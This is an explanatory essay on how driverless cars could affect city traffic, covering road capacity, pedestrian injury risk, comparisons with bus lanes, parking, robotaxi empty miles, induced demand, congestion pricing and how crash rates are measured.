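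A car keeping a two-second gap needs about 100 square metres of road at 50 km/h and 186 at 100 km/h, though the faster car also clears its space sooner. If traffic slows from 30 to 15 km/h, a street can hold about 65 percent more moving cars, but the number passing per hour in each lane falls from 1,420 to 1,170.

Shorter gaps help least where traffic is slowest. Cutting the gap from two seconds to half a second lets a lane hold 3.3 times as many cars at 100 km/h, 2.4 times as many at 30 km/h and 1.9 times as many at 13 km/h. It makes no difference in a standing queue. Narrow vehicles, by contrast, save the most space where traffic is slowest. Two abreast, each takes about a third of an ordinary car's space when parked bumper to bumper, but nearly half at 30 km/h with a two-second gap, because a small vehicle needs just as long a gap as a car.

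### How many cars a district can hold

Midtown Manhattan has 196 residents per hectare and uses 32 percent of its land for roads, according to the Marron Institute. That is about 16 square metres of road per resident, so one car at 30 km/h takes up four residents' share. Counting commuters would make each person's share smaller. In parts of Hanoi, roads cover 9 percent of the land and more than 300 people live on each hectare, which leaves at most 3 square metres of road per resident. A parked car there takes up the share of nearly five residents, and a car at 30 km/h takes up the share of more than 20.

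Traffic flow in a district usually starts to fall long before cars cover its streets. In *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams*, Geroliminis and Daganzo (2007) examined about 10 square kilometres of central Yokohama, using 500 detectors in the road and 140 taxis with GPS. Readings from a single detector scattered widely, but averages across all the detectors fell along one smooth curve, which was the same on a weekday and at the weekend. The curve resembles the arch for a single road, with total flow rising to a peak and then falling as more cars enter the district.

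Flow peaked when vehicles were standing or passing over the detectors 30 percent of the time. The average speed was then 13 km/h, including stops, although the limit on the main streets was 50. The number of trips completed per hour rose and fell in proportion to the flow, and cars travelled an average of 2.3 kilometres within the district. This gives a simple relation:

trips completed per hour = cars in the district × average speed / average distance

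Suppose traffic flow in a district peaks when 6,000 cars are on its streets, moving at an average of 13 km/h. If trips are as long as those in Yokohama, the cars complete about 34,000 trips an hour. If another 3,000 cars enter and the average speed drops to 6 km/h, the total falls by almost a third, to about 23,000 trips an hour.

Other cities may not have so neat a curve, according to *Properties of a well-defined Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram for urban traffic*, because it depends on how evenly cars are spread over the streets. Two districts with the same number of cars can have different flows if all the cars in one are queuing on the same avenue.

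Automation would probably raise the peak but do less for a district already past it, where many cars are standing still. Keeping some cars out would help more. Geroliminis and Daganzo suggest pricing, rationing, or holding traffic at the edge of the district, as Zurich does. Templeton proposes a finer version in which each car books a place on the roads along its route, and leaves later or goes another way if those roads are full. He notes that cars with early bookings need somewhere to wait, and that city streets, unlike motorway ramps, have no room for them. A human driver with a phone could also follow such a booking.

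### Why automation cannot simply raise city speeds

A computer's faster response seems to justify higher speed limits. Suppose a driver responds in 1.5 seconds, a computer responds in 0.5, and both brake at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, the driver needs 17 metres to stop and the computer needs 8.5. The computer could travel at 46 km/h and still stop within 17 metres.

Two cars with the same stopping distance can still pose different dangers. If a person steps out 12 metres ahead, a human driver at 30 km/h hits them before the brakes take effect. A computer driving at 30 km/h stops with 3.5 metres to spare, but at 50 km/h it slows only to 38 km/h before hitting the person, so the impact is harder than with the human driver.

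In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) used 202 American crashes involving people aged 16 or older to estimate how a pedestrian's risk changes with the vehicle's speed. By their formula, an average adult in their sample has about a 16 percent risk of serious injury or death at 30 km/h and a 29 percent risk at 38 km/h. The risk of death alone is much lower at city speeds but climbs steeply, from 10 percent at 50 km/h to 50 percent at 68 km/h and 90 percent at 86 km/h.

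Older sources put the risk of death far higher. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of Toronto, cites one source that puts the chance of surviving a 50 km/h impact below 20 percent, and a meta-analysis that puts the risk of death at 30 km/h at 5 percent. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, because minor ones often go unreported. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting their crashes to match national statistics, so their lower figures are more credible for American adults. They still found a 10 percent risk of serious injury, a common limit for a "safe" impact, at only 24 km/h. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) concludes that even a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit may be too high in busy city centres.

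Vehicle height also affects the risk of serious injury. At 56 km/h, the risk is 52 percent with a car of median height and 91 percent with a pickup truck of median height. At 24 km/h, it is 9 percent with the car and 11 percent with the pickup. Lower vehicles would therefore make fast streets less dangerous but change little on slow ones.

As on a motorway, higher speeds would bring little extra capacity. With a two-second gap, going from 30 to 50 km/h raises the flow of an open lane by only 9 percent. Journeys might even become slower. Templeton expects people to step into the road more often once they know every car will yield, and thinks the constant braking could cause congestion in a place like New York.

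### People per lane

Without more speed or more street space, a street can move more people only by fitting more of them into the same space. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), which represents American city transport departments, compares types of lane in its *Transit Street Design Guide*, quoted in Streetsblog San Francisco's *How Can Cities Move More People Without Wider Streets?*. NACTO states its assumptions for private cars, but the transit loads and frequencies in this table are examples that would produce its figures.

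| Use of one lane | People per hour | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 600 to 1,600 | 600 to 800 cars with one or two people each |
| Bus lane | Up to 8,000 | 60 people every 27 seconds, or 100 every 45 |
| Transitway, for buses or rail | Up to 25,000 | About 420 people every minute |

The transit figures are maximums, and few streets have enough passengers to reach them. One full 60-person bus every three minutes carries 1,200 people an hour, which is within the range for private cars. A bus with 20 people every ten minutes carries only 120 an hour, so a lane reserved for it would waste most of the lane's capacity.

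The next table shows how far automation could close the difference. It starts with 700 cars an hour, each carrying 1.5 people, and shows how often a bus with 60 people would have to come to carry the same number of people.

| Car flow | People per hour | Equivalent bus service |
|---|---|---|
| Today, 700 cars | 1,050 | One every 3.4 minutes |
| Doubled, 1,400 | 2,100 | One every 1.7 minutes |
| Tripled, 2,100 | 3,150 | One every 69 seconds |

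In this example, cars that follow only as closely as they safely can on their own would raise the flow at a light by about two thirds, from roughly 1,050 people an hour to some 1,750. If the flow tripled, the lane would carry about 40 percent as many people as a full bus lane can, and an eighth as many as a transitway can. The flow would have to be 7.6 times as high to match the bus lane and 24 times as high to match the transitway. NACTO's busiest car lane, with two people in every car, would carry 4,800 people an hour if its flow tripled, which is still fewer than a full bus lane can carry.

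Doubling or tripling car flow would change which streets need a bus lane. NACTO's *Transit Frequency Volume* recommends protecting buses from other traffic when they come at least every three minutes. At about that frequency, a lane of full buses also starts to carry more people than a lane of today's cars. If automation tripled car flow, a bus lane would need a full bus almost every minute to carry more people than a car lane. It could still be worth having for its reliability, or for people who can't afford a robotaxi.

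Where buses and cars share a lane, a bus needs far fewer passengers to use space better than cars. A bus 12 metres long with a two-second gap takes about 89 square metres at 30 km/h. With three people on board, it uses less street space per person than today's cars. It needs five to match ordinary cars with half-second gaps, and eight to match the one-seat vehicles. These figures leave out the time a bus spends at stops, when it may block the lane.

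### Parking and the kerb

Private cars spend most of the day parked, so parking can take more of a city's space than driving does. Suppose a commuter drives 5 kilometres each way at 30 km/h and parks on the street for eight hours. The moving car occupies 65 square metres for 20 minutes in total, or about 22 square-metre hours. The parked car occupies 14 square metres for eight hours, or 112 square-metre hours, about five times as much.

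Roads and parking typically take 10 to 20 percent of urban land where many people own cars, and can take more than half in commercial centres, according to the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Transportation Cost and Benefit Analysis II* (2021). The United States has two to six off-street parking spaces per vehicle, according to Planetizen's *Land for Vehicles or People?*. A car park space of 2.5 by 5 metres, with a 6-metre aisle shared with the opposite row, takes about 20 square metres including its share of the aisle. At that size, each American car would have 40 to 120 square metres of off-street parking, which may be more than the road space it needs to drive at 30 km/h.

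Automated cars could park more tightly because nobody has to open a door. Bertaud (2015), in *Self-Driving Cars in the Evolving Urban Landscape*, suggests that fleets could park in lines with no space between the cars. In practice they would need some clearance. With 20 centimetres added to both its length and its width, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up 9.4 square metres, less than half the area of an ordinary parking space and its share of the aisle. Parking in lines suits a robotaxi fleet because the first car in the line can take the next passenger. If the cars were privately owned, others would have to move whenever someone wanted one from the middle.

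Sharing cars would save much more space. Loro's *Driverless taxis, driverless buses, and the future urban mobility mix* describes a model of Lisbon by the International Transport Forum, a think tank at the OECD. In one scenario, shared driverless taxis replaced cars and buses but the subway kept running, and the city no longer needed close to 95 percent of its parking spaces. Loro adds that this requires traffic to keep flowing, because slower traffic would require a larger fleet and more places to keep it. The saving also depends on taxis parking between passengers, because a taxi that circles at 15 km/h takes up nearly three times as much street as one that parks.

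Robotaxis need kerb space to drop people off, and the land they free in car parks is elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at an office building within an hour, in cars with 1.5 people each, and each of the 667 cars stops for one minute. On average, 11 cars are at the kerb at once. Because arrivals are uneven, the building needs about 16 spaces for at least 19 cars in 20 to find one free. If each space is 7 metres long, so that cars can pull in and out, the spaces take up about 110 metres of kerb, probably the whole side of a block. If people take two minutes to get out, 22 cars are there at once on average.

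Those 16 spaces would replace 667 parking spaces, or more than 13,000 square metres of car park. But buses also stop at the kerb, lorries unload there and cyclists ride along it. If the same 1,000 people came in full buses, 17 buses would stop for a minute each, and a single bus stop would be empty most of the time. A car that finds no space may stop in the traffic lane. If the lane carries 800 cars an hour, a one-minute stop holds up 13 others.

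Templeton suggests that automated cars could park on a street while traffic is light and leave when the city needs the lane. A 100-metre block has room for about 16 parked cars. Without them, the kerb lane could carry another 600 to 800 cars an hour by NACTO's figures, or far more people if buses used it. But every block along the route must be clear, and a single human-driven car left behind would block the lane even if its owner got a ticket.

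### Whether cars could replace transit in a dense city

In *will driverless cars abolish buses?*, on his blog Human Transit, the transit planner Jarrett Walker argues that no kind of car can replace transit in dense cities, which by definition have little space per person. He defines a car as a separate enclosed vehicle for each passenger or party. His reasoning is that strangers in separate vehicles take up far more room than strangers sitting side by side on a bus, even if the vehicles are small and drive themselves.

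In Human Transit's *no, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities*, Walker concedes that automated cars will use space better than today's cars, and that driverless taxis will be more efficient than transit in low-density suburbs. He adds that even in cities the taxis would not always be available when people need them, because surges in demand leave many of them in the wrong place.

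One of his readers objected that the argument lacks numbers. In the reader's city, about as many people enter the centre at rush hour by transit as by car, so doubling the capacity of the streets would be enough to do without transit. The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. If transit carries a share s of the people and the rest come by car, car flow has to rise to

1 / (1 − s)

times its present level. At a share of 50 percent, that is twice today's flow. In Singapore, where Loro reports that 63 percent of peak trips go by transit, it is at least 2.7 times. At 80 percent it is five times. If half the cars on the road were empty, each of these figures would double.

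One-seat vehicles with half-second gaps could in principle carry about four times as many people per lane, so geometry alone does not settle the question. But everyone would have to use them, and the estimate leaves out kerb space. For ordinary cars, the two-thirds gain that seems safe at traffic lights is not enough even in the reader's city. Walker's conclusion holds for dense centres with cars of today's size, but is less certain for a fleet of tiny vehicles, which nobody has built yet.

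Studies that find enough room for cars tend to rely on side streets. In the Lisbon model, replacing all transit with taxis that carry one passenger at a time more than doubled the distance driven at peak hours, yet travel times hardly rose. The model assumed that traffic was using less than 40 percent of the city's road capacity, and it sent much of the extra traffic down quiet local streets. Whether to count those streets as spare capacity is a political decision. Commenting on Loro's article, Walker objected that children play on them and that many cities are taking such space back from cars.

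Bertaud, by contrast, starts from trips between suburbs. The largest cities now cover more than 5,000 square kilometres, and jobs have spread through them. Most American commuters travel from one suburb to another, and only about a third travel within or into the urban core. Too few people make the same suburban trip at the same time to fill a bus, so Bertaud sees shared fleets of small self-driving vehicles as a promising way to serve them. He still calls transit efficient for trips within and into dense centres, and says that Midtown Manhattan could not do without the subway or the motorcycle. He and Walker differ mainly over which trips a city should plan for, and the answer may vary by district.

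Templeton is the most optimistic of the three. He expects small vehicles to triple road capacity and closer spacing to double it, and thinks better management could bring the total gain to tenfold. The first two factors multiply to six, which matches the gain in vehicles calculated above for 30 km/h, but the number of people carried rises only about fourfold. He also estimates a 40 percent gain if 60 percent of solo drivers switch to narrow cars that travel side by side in a lane, but that gain requires 60 percent of all cars to be narrow. If three quarters of cars carry only a driver, the gain is 29 percent, assuming every narrow car is paired with another.

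Templeton's highest figure for a city speed is 17,000 people an hour in one lane at 30 mph (48 km/h). He assumes two columns of one-seat vehicles side by side, in convoys of 20, with 60 centimetres between vehicles and three extra seconds between convoys. A traffic light that is green half the time would cut this to about 8,500, roughly the capacity of a full bus lane. He expects convoys to come late, because one failure could hurt many people and a convoy has trouble avoiding a pedestrian who steps into the road.

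Some of his other gains come from managing the road rather than from the cars. On a motorway with three lanes each way, giving five lanes to the busier direction at rush hour raises that direction's capacity by two thirds. The other direction is left with one lane and loses two thirds of its capacity, which is a problem if empty cars have to return that way for their next passengers.

Templeton acknowledges that the gains are unproven and will be smaller in practice than the theoretical maximum. If small vehicles still can't carry everyone at rush hour, he proposes that robotaxis take people to a transfer point to board a train or an automated bus for the crowded part of the trip.

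## Empty running, extra trips and road pricing

Driverless cars can use up added road capacity by travelling empty and by making travel easier, which encourages new trips. California's reporting rules for robotaxis now make it possible to measure the empty running.

### How far Waymo's cars drive without passengers

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed the monthly totals that Waymo reports to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between August 2023 and December 2025, the company's cars completed 13.8 million trips in the state, carried 19.3 million passengers and drove 86.3 million miles. The cars had a passenger on board for 53.6 percent of those miles.

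The reports divide empty running into the distance a car drives while waiting for a request or moving to a better place to wait, and the distance it drives to a confirmed pick-up. Pick-up miles fell slowly but steadily as a share of the total, probably because a larger fleet with more customers usually has a car nearby. The share of waiting miles fluctuated without a trend.

In the first month, only 36 percent of miles had a passenger. That share rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8 over the whole period. In the state data for July to September 2026, 47.9 percent of miles had no rider, so the occupied share has since fallen to about 52 percent.

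By the end of 2025, a car went about 18 minutes between passengers. If it drove its 2.8 empty miles in that time, it averaged about 9 mph (15 km/h), so it either kept moving at the pace of downtown traffic or drove faster and stood still for part of the time.

Uber and Lyft drivers do about as badly, driving more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger, according to an estimate Abdelhalim cites. In Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot*, the journalist David Zipper recalls that industry insiders assured him robotaxis would cut empty running to very low levels. In the same article, Abdelhalim explains that robotaxis set out from depots and have to spread across the city, while human drivers start from their homes and are already spread out.

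### What empty running does to a capacity gain

Suppose a street carries 1,000 private cars an hour, all occupied. Automated cars replace them and double the flow to 2,000, but they are occupied for only 54 percent of their miles, like Waymo's. The street then carries 1,080 occupied cars an hour, a gain of 8 percent.

The flow of vehicles would have to rise by 85 percent to keep the number of occupied cars the same. The gain of about two thirds that seems safe at traffic lights falls short of that. It would give 1,670 cars an hour, of which about 900 would be occupied, 10 percent fewer than today.

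Waymo's trips average 1.4 passengers, but its cars carry only about 0.76 people when averaged over all the miles they drive, including empty ones. That is about half the 1.5 assumed for private cars in earlier examples. If robotaxis like these replaced all the private cars on a street, about twice as many vehicles would have to pass through to move the same number of people.

This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every car is a robotaxi and that robotaxis run empty as often at rush hour as they do on average over a month. They probably run empty less often when demand is high. Private cars also waste some distance, for instance when their drivers look for parking.

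### Why a larger or shared fleet might do better

Pick-up distances should keep falling as fleets grow. If idle cars are scattered at random, with n of them per square kilometre, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is

1 / (2√n) kilometres

With one idle car per square kilometre, that distance is 500 metres, and with four it is 250. Each further halving takes four times as many idle cars, so each added car shortens the distance by less.

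Waiting miles don't shrink in the same way, because every extra car also needs somewhere to wait. An operator could nearly eliminate these miles by parking its cars between rides, if it had the spaces and a reason to pay for them.

Some empty running would remain even then. Suppose 200 rides go into a city centre in the morning for every 100 that leave it. To fetch more commuters, 100 of the cars have to drive out empty, so a quarter of all journeys in and out carry nobody, however good the dispatching is.

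Sharing rides would help most. If two parties of Waymo's average size rode together for the whole distance, a car would carry an average of 1.5 people over all its miles, including empty ones. That would only match the private car, and the figure excludes detours to collect the second party.

### The shared fleets of the simulations

Much of the early optimism about driverless fleets came from simulations that assumed a lot of sharing. The best known is the Lisbon model described earlier, from the International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015). Its self-driving fleet had to provide the trips people make today, with the same origins, destinations and times.

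| Scenario | Cars needed, compared with today | Distance driven, whole day | Distance driven, peak hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers share, subway keeps running | 10% | +6% | +9% |
| One passenger at a time, no subway | Just over 20% | +89% | +103% |

The Forum said the first increase at peak hours was manageable but the second was not. When it tested a transition in which the fleet takes over only half of car travel, the distance driven rose by 30 to 90 percent.

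The OECD's *Shared Mobility* describes a second Lisbon simulation, which again replaced all car and bus trips with shared vehicles. According to ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, the simulated fleet of shared taxis and small taxi-buses eliminated congestion with only 3 percent as many vehicles as today.

The Forum's prediction in the first study that each car would travel nearly 200 kilometres a day has come true. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Abdelhalim calculates that Waymo's Californian cars averaged 46,675 miles each in 2025, or about 206 kilometres a day.

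The assumption about sharing has not held so far. Abdelhalim takes the steady average of 1.4 passengers a trip as a sign that few riders share. The fleets also operate alongside private cars and buses instead of replacing them, which is closer to the Forum's transition scenario than to its best case.

Real robotaxis probably also run empty more than the simulated ones did. If cars that carried passengers for the same share of their distance as Waymo's replaced today's car trips one for one, the distance driven would rise by 85 percent. The increase in the Lisbon model's worst case is barely larger, even though its taxis also replaced every transit trip.

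### Why extra capacity attracts extra traffic

Traffic on a busy road settles at the level where one more trip is barely worth the time and money it takes. If the road gains capacity, delays shrink and more trips become worthwhile. People drive further, travel at busier times or move to places with a longer commute. The new traffic then brings back some or all of the delay.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured how strong this effect is. They compared the length of interstate highway lanes with the distance driven on them in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They wanted to know ρ in

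ln(distance driven) = constant + ρ × ln(lane kilometres) + other factors

If ρ is zero, new lanes attract no traffic, and if it is 1, 10 percent more lanes bring about 10 percent more driving.

Simply comparing cities could mislead, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow or where they want to revive a declining economy. Duranton and Turner therefore used only the differences in today's road network that they could predict from maps of the 1947 interstate plan, the railways of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. An explorer's route could influence where a highway runs, but after accounting for population and geography, it could hardly affect how much people want to drive 150 years later.

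Their preferred estimate of ρ is 1.03, with a standard error of 0.11, so traffic grew about as fast as the roads did. Cruder methods gave similar values, from 0.86 to 1.00. Duranton and Turner also estimated where the new traffic came from:

- Households that drove more accounted for 9 to 39 percent of it.
- Trucks and other commercial traffic accounted for 19 to 29 percent.
- People who moved to the area accounted for 5 to 21 percent.
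- Traffic diverted from other roads accounted for at most 10 percent.

If letting cars follow each other more closely attracted traffic the way new lanes do, a motorway network with a third more capacity would eventually carry a third more traffic at about the old speeds. More people would benefit from being able to travel, but the roads would still be congested.

The comparison is limited because Duranton and Turner's best evidence is for interstates, and traffic on other main roads probably grows a little more slowly than road space does. A new highway also gives access to new places, while automation would add capacity to existing roads, including empty ones where drivers would not notice it. On congested roads, however, there is little reason to expect drivers to respond differently to capacity added by software.

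### Households with a chauffeur

Automation also changes how people feel about time in the car, and it lets them send the car out alone. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) imitated both in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles* by giving 43 households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. The chauffeur drove one of the household's own cars and ran errands in it. Most households had the service for one week and nine had it for two. Harb and colleagues tracked the adults' phones and the cars during the service, for a week before it and for a week after.

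The distance the households travelled by car rose by 60 percent. Trips with only the chauffeur in the car made up 47.5 percent of the increase. The summary's figure of "over half" is true only if it includes trips with just children, friends or relatives on board. On most of the empty trips, the chauffeur was driving home or going to pick somebody up.

Excluding empty trips, the number of trips rose by 3 percent, which could be due to chance. But the trips were longer, and more of them were by car. Transit trips fell by about 70 percent, ride-hailing trips by more than half and cycling trips by more than a third.

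The increase was 121 percent for older people and 18 percent for families with children, whose schedules left little room for change. One household, made up of an older person and a disabled person who could not drive, travelled eight times as far by car as before. The chauffeur cut the disabled person's commute from an hour by transit to half an hour. Such results suggest that not all extra travel is waste.

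Several features of the experiment make the 60 percent uncertain:

- Only car owners took part, 88 percent of them had a university degree, and two thirds said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars.
- A third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week. Leaving out trips that started or ended outside the region reduces the increase to 44 percent.
- On the other hand, 70 percent said they would have used a real self-driving car more, and about half felt uncomfortable with the chauffeur present.
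- Only nine households used transit in the ordinary weeks, so the fall in transit trips rests on few people.

The households also added their trips while everyone else used the roads as before. If a whole city did the same, congestion would discourage some of the new trips, so the increase is a better estimate of growth in demand than of growth in actual traffic. Even so, an increase that large would use up nearly all of a two-thirds gain in capacity.

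*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, an earlier pilot with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, also found sizable increases in distance traveled and number of trips.

The experiment suggests that a privately owned driverless car would run empty less than a robotaxi. About 18 percent of the households' total distance was driven empty. At that rate, doubling the flow of cars would raise the number of occupied cars by 64 percent, compared with 8 percent at Waymo's rate.

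### Which trips robotaxis replace

The traffic a robotaxi ride adds depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi with the same share of empty driving as Waymo's cars drives about 9.3 kilometres in total to carry someone 5 kilometres.

| The passenger would otherwise have | Distance driven before | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft that runs empty for 40% of its miles | 8.3 km | 0.9 km |
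| Driven a private car | 5 km | 4.3 km |
| Taken transit, walked, cycled or stayed at home | 0 km | 9.3 km |

Indirect evidence from 2025 and 2026 points mainly to the first row. The USC Schaeffer Center found that 5 percent of people in Los Angeles had used a driverless ride service in the past year, while 28 percent had used one with a driver. YipitData, a company that analyses electronic receipts, studied 268 established Uber riders who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. They had averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first half of that year, 72 percent more than riders who never tried Waymo. These early customers already hailed cars often, so many of their Waymo rides probably replaced an Uber or a Lyft, though receipts can't show how many replaced a bus ride or a walk.

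The Eno Center for Transportation's *Executive Summary Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) describes robotaxi companies as competing for riders with both transit and ride-hailing drivers. If robotaxis become cheap, they may draw new riders from the same sources as ride-hailing did. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, tracked the trips of 9,600 people in California's largest urban areas, according to 48 Hills (2024), a San Francisco news site. More than half of the ride-hailing trips replaced walking, cycling, carpooling or transit, or would not have happened at all.

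### Driving slowly to avoid a parking fee

Expensive parking deters many people from driving into city centres. A driverless car can drop off its owner and leave, which removes this deterrent. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, used 86,453 daily car trips to downtown San Francisco to calculate what owners would do with their cars. For each trip, he compared the cost of parking as before, sending the car to a free street space elsewhere, sending it home, and having it cruise around until the owner is ready.

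Cruising costs less per hour the slower the car goes, so an owner saves the most money by sending the car into the slowest traffic. An electric car costs $1.98 an hour to run at 14 km/h, roughly the rush-hour average downtown, but only $0.48 at 2 km/h. Downtown parking averages $2.94 an hour where drivers pay for it.

Millard-Ball simulated traffic in which self-driving cars cruise instead of parking. At each intersection, every cruising car turned into the street where traffic was slowest. The cars did not communicate, but they soon gathered on the same few streets and slowed one another down. Speeds fell below 2 km/h with 4,000 cruising cars, which is less than 15 percent of the number that park downtown at the busiest time.

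Ordinarily, congestion limits itself to some extent, because people dislike sitting in it. An empty car has nobody inside to mind the delay.

Cruising cost $0.48 an hour and was the cheapest choice for 40 percent of trips. Cars kept their existing free parking on another 39 percent of trips, used free street spaces elsewhere on 13 percent and returned home on 8 percent. The average cost of parking or avoiding it fell from $4.66 to $0.48 a trip.

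Cheaper parking attracts more drivers. Millard-Ball assumed an elasticity of −0.3, a typical value in parking studies, which gives

trips after / trips before = (0.48 / 4.66)^−0.3 = 1.98

The number of trips therefore rises by 98 percent. Cruising and driving to distant parking add another 8 percent in distance, for a total increase of 106 percent. If the new trips involve the same detours as the old ones, the total is 113 percent.

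These figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. Studies of parking prices seldom cover a fall of 90 percent, so it is doubtful that their elasticity applies to one. The downtown streets might not have room for twice as many cars, and the city would surely change its parking rules. Millard-Ball calls the result an illustration rather than a prediction.

A city could prevent the slow cruising and still get the extra driving. When he assumed that cars could not find slow traffic and had to cruise at 14 km/h, only 6 percent of them cruised. Most of the cars that no longer cruised went to free street spaces further away, and the total distance driven rose slightly more than it did when cars could cruise slowly.

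Millard-Ball assumed that the cars were privately owned. Robotaxi passengers don't pay for parking either, and operators face the same choice about parking between trips. Abdelhalim estimates that Waymo's cars in California spent 3.5 million hours waiting between rides in 2025, and as far as public information shows, none of that time was in designated parking spaces.

### Charging for the use of the road

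Economists' usual remedy for congestion is to charge for driving where and when roads are full. Suppose one more car delays each of 100 others by three seconds. Together they lose five minutes, but the driver who caused the delay pays nothing. A charge equal to that loss would deter trips worth less than the delay they cause. It would also help keep new trips from filling any added road capacity, so that traffic would stay faster.

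Several cities already charge, and traffic has fallen in each:

- Singapore has charged since 1975. It now varies the price by place and time of day to keep traffic moving within a target range of speeds.
- London introduced a daily fee for its centre in 2003. The number of vehicles entering fell by nearly a fifth, but congestion later returned, partly because roadworks and new space for buses and pedestrians took capacity away from cars.
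- Stockholm provides the clearest test. A trial in 2006 cut traffic into and out of the centre by about a fifth. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended, then fell again after the city made the charge permanent in 2007.
- New York began charging in January 2025, and about a tenth fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year.

This is good evidence that drivers respond to a price. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars, because all four cities designed their charges for vehicles with a driver. A $15 daily fee would come to 75 cents per trip for a robotaxi that makes 20 trips a day, and the car could then circle in the zone at no extra charge. New York instead charges app-based rides $1.50 per passenger trip, so driving around empty adds no charge there either.

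| Charge | What it discourages | How an operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily fee for a zone | Occasional trips by private cars | Pay once and keep the car there all day |
| Per kilometre | Long trips and long empty drives | Have the car crawl while it waits |
| Per minute on the street, moving or parked | Cruising and long waits | Send the car to wait outside the zone |
| Surcharge on empty kilometres | Trips home and to distant parking | Refuse rides to places with few return fares |

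A charge by distance alone could make cruising worse. At $1 per kilometre, a normal trip at 14 km/h costs $14 an hour in charges, while crawling at 2 km/h costs $2. Running costs bring the total for crawling to $2.48 an hour, still less than a $4 parking space.

Millard-Ball proposes charging cars both for time on a public street, whether moving or parked, and for distance or energy use, to cover pollution and other harms. A surcharge on empty cars could be added. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, a time charge of $3.52 an hour removes the saving from cruising. He rejects a ban on cruising because the police would struggle to tell a cruising car from one on an errand. Cheap car parks at the edge of the centre would make driving even cheaper and so increase traffic.

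Abdelhalim wants to start with a fee per mile for robotaxi fleets, which are electric and so pay no fuel tax. He estimates that similar mileage in petrol SUVs would have raised over $2.7 million in fuel tax in 2025, and that parking Waymo's cars while they waited would have cost $17 million to $27 million. The fuel tax works out at 4 cents a mile, or 11 cents for the empty miles of an average trip, which is too little to change how a company runs its fleet. Parking works out at $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $1.50 to $2.30 for an 18-minute wait. A fee that only replaces the fuel tax would help pay for the roads, but reducing empty running probably requires a charge closer to the price of parking.

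### Objections to charging

Readers of an essay in the magazine Works in Progress raised most of the common objections to taxing driverless cars. The most serious is that a tax slows the spread of a technology that may save lives. One reader estimated that if driverless cars could prevent 80 percent of the world's 1.2 million annual road deaths, a three-month delay would result in about 240,000 more deaths.

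That calculation assumes that the charge delays driverless cars everywhere, including the many places without congestion. A tax on driverless cars alone would favour human drivers, but a congestion charge that applies equally to every car would not. A surcharge on empty miles would not apply when owners ride in their driverless cars.

Another objection is that charges fall hardest on people with little money. One reader suggested a tax-free allowance for each person. Harb and colleagues recommend exceptions for older people, disabled people and those on low incomes, who have the most to gain from self-driving cars. But exceptions can weaken a charge. Another reader pointed out that the number of private-hire cars in London rose from 45,000 to over 90,000 after the city licensed Uber in 2012, and that most Uber drivers used hybrids that were exempt from the congestion charge.

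In the chauffeur experiment, the households' cars travelled 60 percent further, and nearly half of the increase involved no passenger. The households made hardly any more trips, which partly supports some readers' doubt that there would be much extra traffic to charge for, since people dislike being in a car even as passengers. A charge on empty miles would target the empty running without stopping anyone from travelling.

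Miles are easier to measure for fleets than for private cars. Robotaxi operators in California already record when each car is waiting, on its way to a pick-up or carrying a passenger, and report the monthly totals to the state. Private owners would need a meter in the car, which raises privacy questions.

Millard-Ball sees a political advantage in introducing a new charge early, because people resist it less when almost nobody has to pay it yet. Once millions of households own a car that can drive itself home from work, they will have a reason to vote against the charge.

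## How the crash record of driverless cars compares with human drivers

Driverless cars can add road capacity by following each other more closely, but only if people can trust a computer to brake in time. The main objection to taxing these cars is that they may save lives. Both points depend on how often the cars crash, which is hard to establish.

When researchers count crashes in the same way for both, Waymo's driverless cars have a much lower crash rate than human drivers. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers in the same metropolitan areas had 4.06 per million. These two rates are not directly comparable, because Waymo had to report even minor bumps that drivers would not normally report, while the human figure includes only crashes that the police recorded.

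### How to build a fair comparison

American drivers generally must report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. A 2021 federal order requires companies to report their automated vehicles' crashes, and until June 2025 it covered any amount of damage. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Researchers can account for this difference in reporting by comparing only crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those that set off an airbag, or by judging from each report whether a person would have called the police.

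Drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police, including 32 percent of injury crashes by a federal estimate. Waymo therefore multiplies the human rate for injury crashes by about 1.47 (1 / 0.68). It does not adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

A driverless fleet's crash record counts the fleet's own vehicles, so the human figure should also count vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower rate makes its relative risk look almost 80 percent higher than it is.

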